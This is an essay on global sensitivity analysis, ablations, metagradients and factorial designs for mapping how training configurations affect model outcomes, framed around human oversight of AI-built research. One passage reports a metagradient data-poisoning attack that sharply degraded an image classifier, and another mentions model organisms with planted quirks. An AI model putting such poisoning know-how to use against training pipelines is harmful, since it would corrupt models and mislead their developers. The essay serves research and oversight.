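# Global sensitivity analysis and design of experiments as maps of how a system would respond to change

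## What is being mapped when a training configuration is varied?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a system's output changes when its inputs change. Design of experiments means planning which settings to try, and in what combinations, so that a limited number of trials answers the question. Scientists and engineers use both when a system is too complicated to understand from its equations or code, as many climate and economic models are. They run the system at different settings and record the outputs. This record is a partial map that gives the output at the settings tried and, with added assumptions, an estimate of the output at other settings.

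Training a neural network is a natural case for such methods. A run starts from a network whose internal numbers (its weights) are random, and an algorithm, the optimiser, adjusts them in many small steps until the network predicts its data well. Before that can begin, someone has to choose the network's architecture, the optimiser, the data, the code and a long list of numerical settings, or hyperparameters. These choices together make up the *training configuration*. There is no reliable way to read off from a configuration how good the finished model will be, so people run it and see. In symbols:

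y = f(x₁, …, xₖ, seed)

The *response* y is the output the experimenter measures. The *factors* x₁ to xₖ are the settings the experimenter varies, and the values each one takes are its *levels*. A numerical factor such as the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's step at each adjustment) might have the levels 0.001 and 0.004. A factor can also be the presence or absence of a component. The *range* of a factor is the span of values the experiment covers, and the *baseline* is the configuration used for comparison, usually the one in current use. Settings that nobody varies are part of f itself, so changing the dataset changes f, and a map made with the old data may not hold for the new data.

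The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with identical factors but different seeds usually end with slightly different responses, so a small gap between two configurations is hard to interpret without knowing how much responses vary between seeds alone. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, accounted for seed variation when they tried to cut the training time of an image classifier. Before any search began, they timed the unmodified recipe over ten seeds and used the result, 26.356 seconds, as their baseline.

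An invented example with two factors illustrates the vocabulary. The first factor is the peak learning rate, which is either low or high. A low rate slows progress, while a high one can make the optimiser overshoot and the run fail. The second factor is the length of warmup, which is either short or long. Warmup is the opening stretch of a run, when the learning rate climbs gradually from near zero to its peak. The response is validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. The baseline is the low rate with short warmup.

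| Validation loss (invented numbers) | Short warmup | Long warmup |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| High learning rate | 3.40 | 3.00 |

The pair of factors is realistic. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025), a language model with 70 million weights trained successfully at a peak learning rate of 0.01 with warmup and did much worse without it. The losses are realistic too. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, varied the same two factors in small language models, and their best runs ended at losses of 3.404 for a model with 60 million weights and 2.983 for one with 350 million.

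The response in this kind of work is usually loss, but an experimenter can map anything measurable. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) covers 61 "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known quirk so that researchers can test their tools on them. The factors included the training objective and the process that generated the training data, and the response was how well four techniques for interpreting a network's internals worked on the trained models. Changing the data process shifted interpretability substantially even among models that showed a quirk equally strongly, so a map of quirk strength would not show this difference.

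When the response is measured also matters. Topollai and Choromanska compared two warmup schedules that both led to successful runs. The longer warmup was behind at first and moved ahead after both warmups had ended. Validation loss is therefore a fully defined response only if the training step is specified.

### Why an overseer would want the map

In an *AI-built configuration*, AI agents proposed, tested and accepted most of the choices. The search by Ning and colleagues is a clear case. Over 1,197 trials on three training tasks, agents suggested changes, edited the code, submitted the runs and used the scores to decide what to try next. After the launch, no human picked a proposal or repaired a failed trial. Practice inside companies is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every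 workday of human labour, while people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own.

An *overseer* is a person or body responsible for judging whether a configuration is understood and safe enough to use or change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automation may erode both. Participants in the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) expected highly automated research to produce fewer outputs that humans can read and leave less time to review them. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose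 the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. However, they also argue that AI systems' work is easier to audit than the equivalent human work because the systems leave extensive logs.

Controlling a system means changing it and expecting a particular result, so an overseer needs to know how the system would respond to a change. For example, the overseer might want to remove a component that looks risky, or lower the learning rate because a run seems unstable. Logs help establish what the agents did, but the agents may never have tried that setting.

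### Explanation as knowledge of what would change

One school in the philosophy of science treats this kind of knowledge as the core of explanation. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) argues that explaining an outcome means being able to answer a range of questions about how it would have differed under other conditions. Its leading example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The textbook derivation gives the strength of the field as λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. A physicist can use this formula to calculate the field in the actual case and how it would change with more charge or at a greater distance. The same derivation method also works for a wire bent into a circle or a coil.

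The derivation is just as informative about what makes no difference. Woodward's list includes whether the wire is copper or iron, and whether experimenter A or experimenter B built it. That last item carries over neatly to AI-built configurations. How the loss depends on the learning rate has nothing to do with who or what chose the learning rate, so an overseer can map the dependence without first recovering the agents' reasons. (The reasons may still matter for other purposes, such as judging whether to trust the agents.)

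The relation at issue is *counterfactual dependence*, meaning that the response would have been different had a factor been different. This definition is too broad. In one sense a storm depends on the barometer reading before it, because a different reading would normally mean different air pressure and so no storm, yet nobody can stop a storm by turning the needle. Woodward therefore counts only the dependence that shows up under an *intervention*. An intervention must be the whole reason that the factor has its new value, and it must affect the response only through that factor, leaving the response's other causes unchanged. It must also not be correlated with those other causes, even by accident. Turning the needle meets these conditions and the storm still arrives, so the barometer does not explain the storm.

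Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, write the account in a form much like the equation for a training run. An explanation states the values of some variables, X₁ = x₁ to Xₙ = xₙ, together with a relationship Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), and derives the outcome y from them. The relationship must still hold, at least approximately, under some interventions that would change the outcome, but it need not be a law of nature. Their example is the height of a plant, Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is water, X₂ is fertiliser and U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula fails if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C, but it still explains the plant's height within a modest range of watering and feeding. They call an explanation deeper when, among other things, its relationship holds under a wider range of interventions. For a map of training runs, the range of each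 factor is therefore part of the claim, and a result is hard to use without it.

A deliberately varied training run comes close to the ideal. The experimenter changes the warmup length in the configuration, leaves everything else alone and trains again from the start. The edit alone determines the new value, and it can affect the loss only through the warmup. If the experimenter also assigns seeds at random, or uses the same set of seeds for every configuration, differences between seeds will not systematically favour one warmup length over another. Training has an advantage here over medicine and farming, where nobody can return the same patient or field to its starting state and try again.

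Hitchcock and Woodward imagine someone watering a plant with a high-pressure hose. The hose damages the plant by a route separate from the extra water, so the result is a poor guide to what water does. The equivalent in training would be an experimenter who raises the learning rate and moves to a newer version of the code at the same time. A subtler case is code that calculates another setting from the learning rate. That setting then changes because the learning rate did, which Woodward's conditions allow, but the result describes the effect of the learning rate in that particular codebase and may not transfer to another.

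Correlations across past training runs are weaker evidence of what a change would do. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 92 open models already trained by various developers. Adding facts about design to model size and the amount of training data improved predictions of performance by 3 to 28% in relative terms. Models trained on a larger share of web text tended to be less truthful. Such findings help predict how a model will perform when its developers make choices in the usual way, but they do not establish what would happen if one developer cut the web text and changed nothing else. The web text may itself reduce truthfulness, but developers who used a lot of it may also have filtered their data less carefully, or differed in some way that no one recorded.

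The two factors in the table have caused this kind of problem in real research. Earlier studies found that the best peak learning rate often falls as training gets longer. Topollai and Choromanska point out that those studies used different warmup rules, and that the choice of rule can itself change which learning rate looks best. Pooling trials from an agent-run search carries a similar risk, because agents choose each new setting based on earlier scores.

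Some philosophers think the interventionist standard is too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a rival tradition that looks for mechanisms and treats a correct account of how output depends on input as only a start. A randomised trial, for example, can establish that a drug works without showing how. Likewise, a map of training runs can show how loss depends on the settings without explaining why. Topollai and Choromanska give an example of such an explanation. In a simplified model of training, one step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining loss along a direction of curvature h by (1 − ηh)². When ηh is just under 2 at the peak learning rate, the multiplier is close to 1, so error in that direction shrinks slowly. The smaller rates during warmup reduce it faster. Someone who understands this mechanism can make a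 better guess about untried settings than someone who has only a table of losses.

The encyclopedia credits a different complaint to Franklin-Hall and Weslake: the standard always favours the most detailed explanation, since finer detail answers more questions about what would have been different. That seems a smaller worry for oversight. An overseer can order a change to the learning rate but cannot practically order changes to a billion individual weights, which is a good reason to prefer the coarser factors.

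### Local and global questions

Questions about a configuration can be *local* or *global*. A local question is about the response near one baseline configuration, for instance whether the loss would rise if the learning rate went up by a tenth. It is expressed as the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the baseline, which is the slope of the response as one factor changes. A global question covers the whole range of every factor, such as which of forty settings matter at all, or whether the effect of one depends on the level of another. Global methods often divide the response's variance among the factors.

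An overseer may need a local analysis to approve a small adjustment to a finished configuration, or a global one to decide which settings deserve careful review. The answer to one question can be a bad answer to the other. For example, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to its extension, as Hooke's law states, until the spring is stretched too far and breaks. Careful measurements of small extensions would describe the spring's behavior in that range very well but wouldn't show where it breaks.

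Global results also have a weakness, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Topollai and Choromanska show this by comparing free tuning with a version that capped warmup at 1,000 steps. In their best runs, warmup lasted 30,000 to 50,000 of the 128,000 steps, and under the cap some high learning rates that had been competitive looked poor. An experimenter who considered only short warmups would have mapped that region accurately but missed the best settings. At the highest learning rates, every capped run failed, so there is no final loss to record there. The experimenter then has to decide whether to treat a failed run as a very bad response or a missing one, and the estimated importance of the learning rate will depend on that decision.

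## What do one-at-a-time changes reveal, and what do they miss?

The simplest way to answer a local question is to change one factor a little, run the system again and compare. This gives an estimate of the partial derivative at the baseline:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xₖ)] / h

Here h is a small change in factor i, and every other factor stays where it was. Raw derivatives are awkward to compare, because a slope per unit of learning rate and a slope per step of warmup are in different units. Analysts therefore often use a scaled form:

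Sᵢ = (xᵢ / y) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The scaled derivative is roughly the percentage change in the response for a 1% change in the factor. The charged wire's field is proportional to 1/r, so its derivative with respect to distance is −λ/(2πε₀r²), which depends on the charge and the distance. The scaled derivative is −1 everywhere, so moving 1% further from any such wire weakens the field by about 1%.

In training, chance variation between seeds limits how small h can usefully be. Suppose the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and raising the learning rate by 1% adds 0.001 to the loss. The difference between two single runs with independent seeds then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, fourteen times the effect. Averaging 200 runs at each setting would only reduce the noise to the size of the effect. Experimenters in machine learning mostly avoid the problem by making big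 changes, such as doubling the learning rate or removing a component.

### Ablation tables

A *one-at-a-time design* consists of a baseline run plus one run for each change to a single factor. With k two-level factors, it takes k + 1 runs. Most *ablation* tables in machine learning papers use this design. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, describes two common patterns. In the leave-one-out pattern, researchers remove each component in turn from the full system. In the add-one-in pattern, they start from a bare baseline, add components one after another, and credit each with the gain at its step. Each addition changes the baseline for the next, so the credit a component gets can depend on when it was added.

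In the invented example with learning rate and warmup, testing one change at a time misses the best setting. From the baseline loss of 3.20 (low rate, short warmup), the high rate alone raises the loss by 0.20 and the long warmup alone lowers it by 0.02. An experimenter who judged each change alone would keep the long warmup, reject the high rate and settle for 3.18. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would give a loss of 3.38, but the true loss is 3.00. This gap of 0.38 is the *interaction*, which factorial experiments measure by also testing both changes together.

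The same two factors look different to someone who starts from the best configuration and ablates it.

| Starting point | Change the rate only | Change the warmup only | Predicted loss with both changes | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate, short warmup (3.20) | +0.20 | −0.02 | 3.38 | 3.00 |
| High rate, long warmup (3.00) | +0.18 | +0.40 | 3.58 | 3.20 |

*Sensitivity Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, warns that local analysis underestimates the importance of factors that interact. That is true of warmup in the first row, but in the second row warmup seems to be worth 0.40, twice what the two changes achieve together. An ablation table can overstate a component's importance as easily as understate it, and adding up the rows can give a meaningless total.

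Real warmup experiments show a similar pattern. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) mapped performance across many combinations of learning rate and warmup length. Longer warmup again made higher learning rates usable, but away from the boundary where training fails, test accuracy depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly on the warmup. Someone who removed warmup at a safe, low learning rate would probably have concluded that it did nothing. Topollai and Choromanska likewise found that the best warmup length grows substantially with the length of training at higher peak learning rates but stays nearly fixed at lower ones.

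In a larger experiment, changing one setting reversed the effect of another. Developers often finish training a language model on a smaller, better collection of text, such as mathematics, and must decide when to introduce it. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs in which the total amount of this better data stayed fixed within each comparison. When the learning rate fell steadily through the final phase, introducing the data early and mixing it with ordinary web text gave the lower final loss on the better data. When the learning rate was constant, saving all the better data for the end gave the lower loss. The reversal appeared in every setup, across two architectures and several data budgets. The paper's explanation is that when the learning rate is small late in training, the model learns little from data introduced then.

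Comparing data schedules under only one of the two learning-rate schedules would have identified the best data schedule for that case, but it would have been the wrong choice under the other. The lowest losses came from adjusting both schedules together. In all 19 sweeps, the best learning-rate schedule kept the rate high after the new data arrived and lowered it only over the last 10 to 40% of the remaining steps.

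Some researchers avoid one-at-a-time ablations because these cannot reveal two components that help only in combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components meant to help a coding agent set up simulations. A one-at-a-time ablation would have needed the fewest runs of the test suite, at five, but the experiment covered eight of the sixteen possible combinations instead.

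### The geometric argument

With more factors, one-at-a-time designs leave more of the possible combinations untried. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) proved this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, hoping to convince modellers.

Rescale every factor so that its range runs from −½ to ½, with the baseline in the middle. The possible settings of k factors then fill a cube with sides of length 1. (For two factors it is a square, and for more than three it is a hypercube.) A one-at-a-time run starts at the centre and moves along one axis by at most ½. Every such run therefore lies inside a ball of radius ½, which touches the middle of each face of the cube and never reaches a corner. The volume of that ball is

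V = π^(k/2) / [2ᵏ · Γ(k/2 + 1)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(6) = 5! = 120. The cube has a volume of 1, so V is also the fraction of the cube that the ball fills. Cook (2016), in *formal methods let you explore the corners*, gives the figures for low dimensions: 78.5% for two factors and 52.4% for three. For ten factors the formula gives π⁵/(1,024 × 120), or about 0.25%.

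One-at-a-time runs on ten inputs all fall within a ball that fills about 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube of possible input values. Nearly all of the cube's volume lies towards its 1,024 corners, each of which is more than three times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that even 0.25% overstates the coverage, because the runs lie only on the axes, in a shape the paper calls a "hypercross", and leave the rest of the ball unexplored.

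The geometry is correct, but unexplored volume is a poor measure of ignorance. Any finite set of runs has zero volume, including the runs of a good global design. What matters is whether the runs already made are enough to predict the others. Suppose that the response is additive:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Sweeping each factor across its range then reveals each curve gᵢ, and adding the curves gives the response everywhere in the cube, including the corners. With ten components that are either present or absent, 11 runs would predict all 1,024 combinations. Saltelli and his co-authors usually say that one-at-a-time methods are adequate only for linear models. That is right for a single derivative, but a full sweep also works for curved effects as long as they add up. Conversely, one-at-a-time designs can fail even in a small space. The warmup example has only four combinations, and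 a design that tries three of them still mispredicts the fourth by 0.38.

The stronger objection is that a one-at-a-time design cannot test its main assumption, that the effects of separate changes add up. No run changes two factors together, so an additive model will fit the results perfectly even if the factors interact. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a short article by Saltelli, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs. Single changes would not detect that, however carefully they were made. A single extra run with all the changes made at once is a partial check. If the loss is far from the sum of the separate effects, something interacts, although a close match could also mean that several interactions cancelled out.

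One-at-a-time methods remain common. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas. In the version published in 2019, they report that 42% failed the elementary requirement to explore the input space properly. The preprint's tables show that this percentage excludes papers with no clear method or no sensitivity analysis; with those included, the one-at-a-time share was 34%. Only about 7% of the papers had a clearly linear model, while 61% had a clearly nonlinear one. The review is strong evidence about how researchers do sensitivity analysis, but weaker evidence that the published conclusions are "false", the word used in its title. The reviewers classified methods and did not rerun the models, so nobody knows how many of these analyses missed an interaction that mattered.

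The review also suggests why modellers stick with the method. They trust their baseline and don't like to go far from it. Changing many inputs at once makes a model more likely to crash, and a full analysis may reveal an embarrassingly wide range of possible outputs. A better reason is that when only one input changes, any change in the output must be due to that input.

### Derivatives through a whole training run

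Changing one factor at a time takes one run per factor, which is practical for ten factors but not for the weights given to each of 100,000 training examples. *Metagradients* are derivatives of a trained model's performance with respect to all of these weights, calculated at once. Researchers had used them on small problems for years before *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made them practical for models with billions of parameters.

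The method treats training as a chain of steps, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z). The state sₜ contains the network's weights and the optimiser's memory after t steps, and z is the list of training choices under study. At the end, the researcher measures a response φ(s_T), such as validation loss. The chain rule then gives

∂f/∂z = Σₜ (∂φ/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ/∂z)

Each term multiplies the direct effect of the choices on one training step by the effect of that step's result on the final response. The computer works backwards from the last step, so it needs every intermediate state in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much space. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and repeats stretches of training to recreate the others. For a run of 1,000 steps, repeatedly split into tenths, it would hold roughly 30 states instead of 1,000 but go through the training about four times. The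 repeats must match the original run exactly, so the random seed has to stay fixed.

In one experiment, z had 270,679 entries, one for each example in a collection of instruction data. Estimating the slopes with separate runs would have taken 270,680 of them. Saltelli and colleagues would still count the metagradient as a one-at-a-time method, since they include every method that takes derivatives at a single point, however efficiently. The metagradient gives the slope along each axis at one baseline but doesn't show how those slopes change elsewhere.

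Engstrom and colleagues handled that limit by taking small steps. They calculated the metagradient, adjusted the choices slightly in the direction of improvement, trained again and recalculated. When they used this method to choose instruction data for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks rose from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7% with the chosen data, and accuracy on a test of general knowledge rose from 41.2% to 42.5%. In another test, 50 steps turned a flat learning rate into a schedule that matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search. The saving was smaller than the step count suggests, because the steps have to happen in sequence and each takes more computation than an ordinary run. The researchers advise against using metagradients to tune only a handful of familiar hyperparameters.

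In their most striking result, they attacked an image classifier by altering 2.5% of its training images, following the slope towards worse performance. This cut its accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A system can be extremely sensitive to a change that nobody would think to try, and an ablation of named components would be unlikely to reveal it.

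Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) extended the method to messier data in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They learned how much weight to give each of about 155,000 human judgements when training a reward model, which scores other models' answers. The learned weights gave a 15% lower loss than equal weights on held-out questions in science, mathematics and coding. Taking derivatives through only one or a few training steps at a time, as some earlier methods did, gave significantly worse results, which suggests that an example's immediate effect can be a poor guide to its effect on the finished model.

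### Where a derivative stops being a guide

A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but an overseer wants to know about finite ones. The second-order Taylor expansion shows what goes missing in between:

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)Δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)ΔᵢΔⱼ

A derivative-based prediction uses only the first two terms. It omits the third, which contains the response's curvature in each factor (where i = j) and the interactions between pairs of factors (where i ≠ j). Doubling every change therefore doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error.

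Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, measured how accurate such predictions are. They calculated the metagradient for a model trained on all its data, used it to predict the loss after removing random sets of examples, and then retrained without those examples to check. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The best existing methods reached about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. The predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature.

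The image classifier also tests the geometric argument. It had tens of thousands of factors, one for each training image, so the fraction of the cube inside the ball was effectively zero. A derivative taken at one point still predicted the effects of random removals almost perfectly, because the response was close to linear over the distances involved. A set of images chosen because they carry the same information might behave quite differently, since removing one could make the others matter more.

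The need for smoothness is a harder limit. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives taken through standard training routines were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the configuration. The loss can be so jagged as a function of the training choices that the slope at one point doesn't predict the loss even at nearby points. They got useful derivatives only after altering the routine, for example by widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly, but the derivatives then describe the altered routine, and an overseer would need evidence that they also apply to the original. There is some evidence that they do, since the poisoned images designed on a smooth version of the classifier also harmed a standard version, though less, cutting its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

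Each metagradient also covers only one output. It can predict how removing any set of examples would affect that output, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, but an overseer concerned about fifty behaviours would need fifty separate calculations. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, each calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the total by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the rest.

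### When the local answer is the right one

Many of an overseer's questions are about one configuration. If a company is about to use the high learning rate with the long warmup and someone asks whether the warmup could be shorter, the one-at-a-time run shows that the loss would rise from 3.00 to 3.40. The average effect of warmup over both learning rates, 0.21, would be misleading here. The direct comparison requires enough seeds to separate the effect from chance, but no statistical model or assumption of additivity.

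Local methods also need few runs. For forty components, a one-at-a-time design takes 41 runs, compared with about 1.1 trillion for every combination. The results can identify components that deserve closer study, and screening methods such as Morris's make them less dependent on one baseline by repeating single changes from many baselines. Metagradients are similarly useful for studying a finished model. Because the seed is fixed, they estimate how that particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas most earlier methods could predict only the average over new training runs.

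*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* lists questions that a clean ablation doesn't answer, including whether the component would help on another benchmark and whether the components are independent. Independence matters as soon as anyone acts on the table. Suppose the company shortens the warmup despite the drawback. In the old table, lowering the learning rate makes the loss worse by 0.18, but with the short warmup it would make the loss better by 0.20. An automated search that keeps or reverts one change at a time has the same problem, since every change it keeps can make its earlier decisions out of date.

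## How do factorial experiments detect interactions?

A *factorial experiment* varies several factors together, in a balanced set of combinations, to show how the effect of one factor changes with the settings of the others. The method comes from agriculture, where the standard advice in the 1920s was to ask nature few questions, ideally one at a time. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) called this view "wholly mistaken" and argued that large, complex experiments were much more efficient than simple ones.

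In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) illustrated the problem with an imaginary dispute over a new crop. One researcher tests fertilisers on what looks like the best variety, while a colleague compares varieties using a standard amount of fertiliser. After three years the colleague announces a better variety. The fertiliser results then apply to a variety nobody will grow, and the colleague has compared the varieties using an amount of fertiliser nobody will recommend. If they had grown every variety with every amount of fertiliser, they would know whether the varieties respond differently to it.

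### Contrasts

In the simplest factorial design each factor has two levels, coded −1 and +1. With k factors there are 2ᵏ combinations, and a *full factorial* tries all of them. The experimenter measures each effect with a *contrast*, which is the average response in one half of the runs minus the average in the other half:

e_A = (2/N) · Σ z_A y

Here N is the number of runs, y is the response of each run, and z_A is the run's sign (−1 or +1) for effect A. For a main effect, the sign is the factor's coded level. For an interaction, it is the product of the coded levels of the factors involved. These are the signs for the invented example with learning rate and warmup:

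| Run | Learning rate (L) | Warmup (W) | Product (LW) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate, short warmup | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3.20 |
| High rate, short warmup | +1 | −1 | −1 | 3.40 |
| Low rate, long warmup | −1 | +1 | −1 | 3.18 |
| High rate, long warmup | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3.00 |

Applying each column of signs to the losses gives three contrasts:

- Learning rate: (−3.20 + 3.40 − 3.18 + 3.00)/2 = +0.01
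- Warmup: (−3.20 − 3.40 + 3.18 + 3.00)/2 = −0.21
- Interaction: (3.20 − 3.40 − 3.18 + 3.00)/2 = −0.19

Adding up the separate changes missed the true loss by 0.38, and the interaction contrast is half that size, 0.19. Yates included the factor of one half so that all the contrasts would be equally precise and easy to combine. Warmup's average effect is −0.21, so its effect is −0.21 − 0.19 = −0.40 at the high learning rate and −0.21 + 0.19 = −0.02 at the low rate.

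The learning rate matters a great deal, but its main effect is almost zero because its effects at the two warmup lengths nearly cancel when averaged. Raising it worsens the result by 0.20 with a short warmup and improves it by 0.18 with a long one.

In a pea experiment that Yates analysed, nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds without potash and by 19.6 pounds with it. The main effect of nitrogen is the average of these figures, 33.7, and the interaction is half the difference between them, −14.1. Potash reduced the yield on average. Yates pointed out that if the separate figures were right, a researcher who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have wrongly dismissed its effect as trivial. However, the interaction was not statistically significant, so Yates recommended the average effects as the best estimates.

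### Why factorials use runs efficiently

A full factorial uses runs efficiently because every run contributes to every contrast. Suppose there are three factors and eight runs, and each result has random variance σ². A one-at-a-time design has four settings, so each gets two runs, and the estimate of each effect has a variance of σ²/2 + σ²/2 = σ². A full factorial estimates each effect by comparing four runs with the other four, which gives a variance of σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. The one-at-a-time design would need 16 runs to match that. With k factors and the runs split equally between settings, it needs (k + 1)/2 times as many runs as the factorial to reach the same variance.

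The factorial design also estimates interactions from the same eight runs. If there are none, each main effect estimates the same quantity as the one-at-a-time result, but more precisely. If factors do interact, the experimenter can estimate the effect of one factor at a single level of another, but this uses only half the runs, so the standard error is √2 times as large.

Yates applied this idea to weighing seven light objects on a scale that needs a zero correction. Weighing each object alone and then reading the empty scale takes eight weighings. Yates also used eight weighings, but of chosen groups, with each object on the scale four times, and estimated each weight with a quarter of the variance. This fourfold reduction matches (k + 1)/2 for k = 7 factors. The method works because weights add up. Estimating seven weights and a zero correction uses all the information in eight weighings,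 leaving none to detect interactions.

### Fractions and aliasing

A full factorial doubles in size with each new factor, from 32 runs for five factors to 1,024 for ten. A *fractional factorial* uses only a balanced half, quarter or smaller share of the combinations. The drawback is *aliasing*, in which some effects have identical signs in every run and so share a single contrast.

Suppose the experimenter adds a third factor, gradient clipping, which caps the size of each weight update, but can still afford only four runs. They could copy the signs for clipping from the product column of the table. Clipping is then on for the low rate with short warmup and the high rate with long warmup, and off for the other two runs.

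Suppose clipping has no effect, so the four losses are the same as before. The runs with clipping average 3.10 and the runs without it average 3.29. This difference of 0.19 comes from the interaction between learning rate and warmup, but it looks like an effect of clipping. More seeds would measure the difference more precisely without removing this confusion. Running the other four combinations would remove it. In those runs, the average loss would be 0.19 higher with clipping than without, so averaging the differences from the two halves would give clipping's true effect of zero.

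A *defining relation* shows which effects a fraction mixes together. In this example, the rule for choosing the runs was C = LW, where C is clipping. Any column of signs multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I, so multiplying both sides of the rule by C gives the defining relation, I = LWC. Multiplying this relation by any effect gives that effect's alias. The aliases are L = WC, W = LC and C = LW, so each main effect is mixed with an interaction.

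Box and Hunter (1961) graded two-level fractional designs by *resolution*, the number of letters in the shortest "word" (such as LWC) in the defining relation.

| Resolution | Simplest alias of a main effect | Simplest alias of a two-factor interaction |
|---|---|---|
| III | A two-factor interaction | A main effect |
| IV | A three-factor interaction | Another two-factor interaction |
| V | A four-factor interaction | A three-factor interaction |

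The resolution a paper reports is worth checking. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes an eight-run design for five factors as resolution IV. The design sets D = AB and E = AC, which gives the three-letter words ABD and ACE, so it is resolution III. The error probably did little harm, because the researchers analysed balanced sets of hundreds or thousands of images instead of the eight-run design.

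With four factors, the rule D = ABC gives resolution IV in eight runs. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes such an experiment on the stability of a chemical product. The main effects of acid, catalyst, temperature and monomer are not confounded with two-factor interactions, but the same contrast estimates both the acid-catalyst interaction and the temperature-monomer interaction.

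The eight-combination experiment in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used the same layout. The four components tested were a documentation search tool, a validator the agent could call, a compulsory check before the agent finished, and a sheet of remembered conventions. On 17 validation tasks, scored from 0 to 1, the search tool lowered the average score by 0.037. The other three main effects were within about 0.011 of zero.

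If search and the compulsory check helped only in combination, the eight runs could show that an interaction existed but not which pair was responsible, because that interaction shares a contrast with the one between the validator and the memory sheet. Calculated from the published scores, the shared contrast is −0.010, about the size of its standard error, so there was little effect to attribute to either pair. The researchers also ran a ninth combination, with everything except search. It scored 0.911, compared with the 0.923 predicted from the main effects, a difference that chance could explain.

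Larger fractions of a factorial design can separate main effects from two-factor interactions. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an experiment on six ways of modifying the feedback given with clinical audits. The experimenters randomly assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 possible combinations. Half of a six-factor design can be chosen so that each main effect is mixed only with a five-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction only with a four-factor one.

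### Five changes to a language model

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) applied a resolution V design to five published improvements to language models. Developers usually measure such improvements against different baselines, so it is hard to know whether combining the improvements will preserve the gains.

Three of the changes affect attention or the feed-forward layers. Attention lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layers process each token separately. The other two changes affect the optimiser and the scaling of signals inside the network. The table gives the contrast for each change in nats per token, the unit of validation loss. A negative contrast means the change lowered the loss.

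| Change | What it involves | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (E) | In seven of eight layers, 32 small feed-forward networks, of which each token uses three, plus one that every token uses | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| Muon (M) | A different optimiser for the hidden weight matrices, with its own learning rate | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid (H) | Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of fixed size, in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
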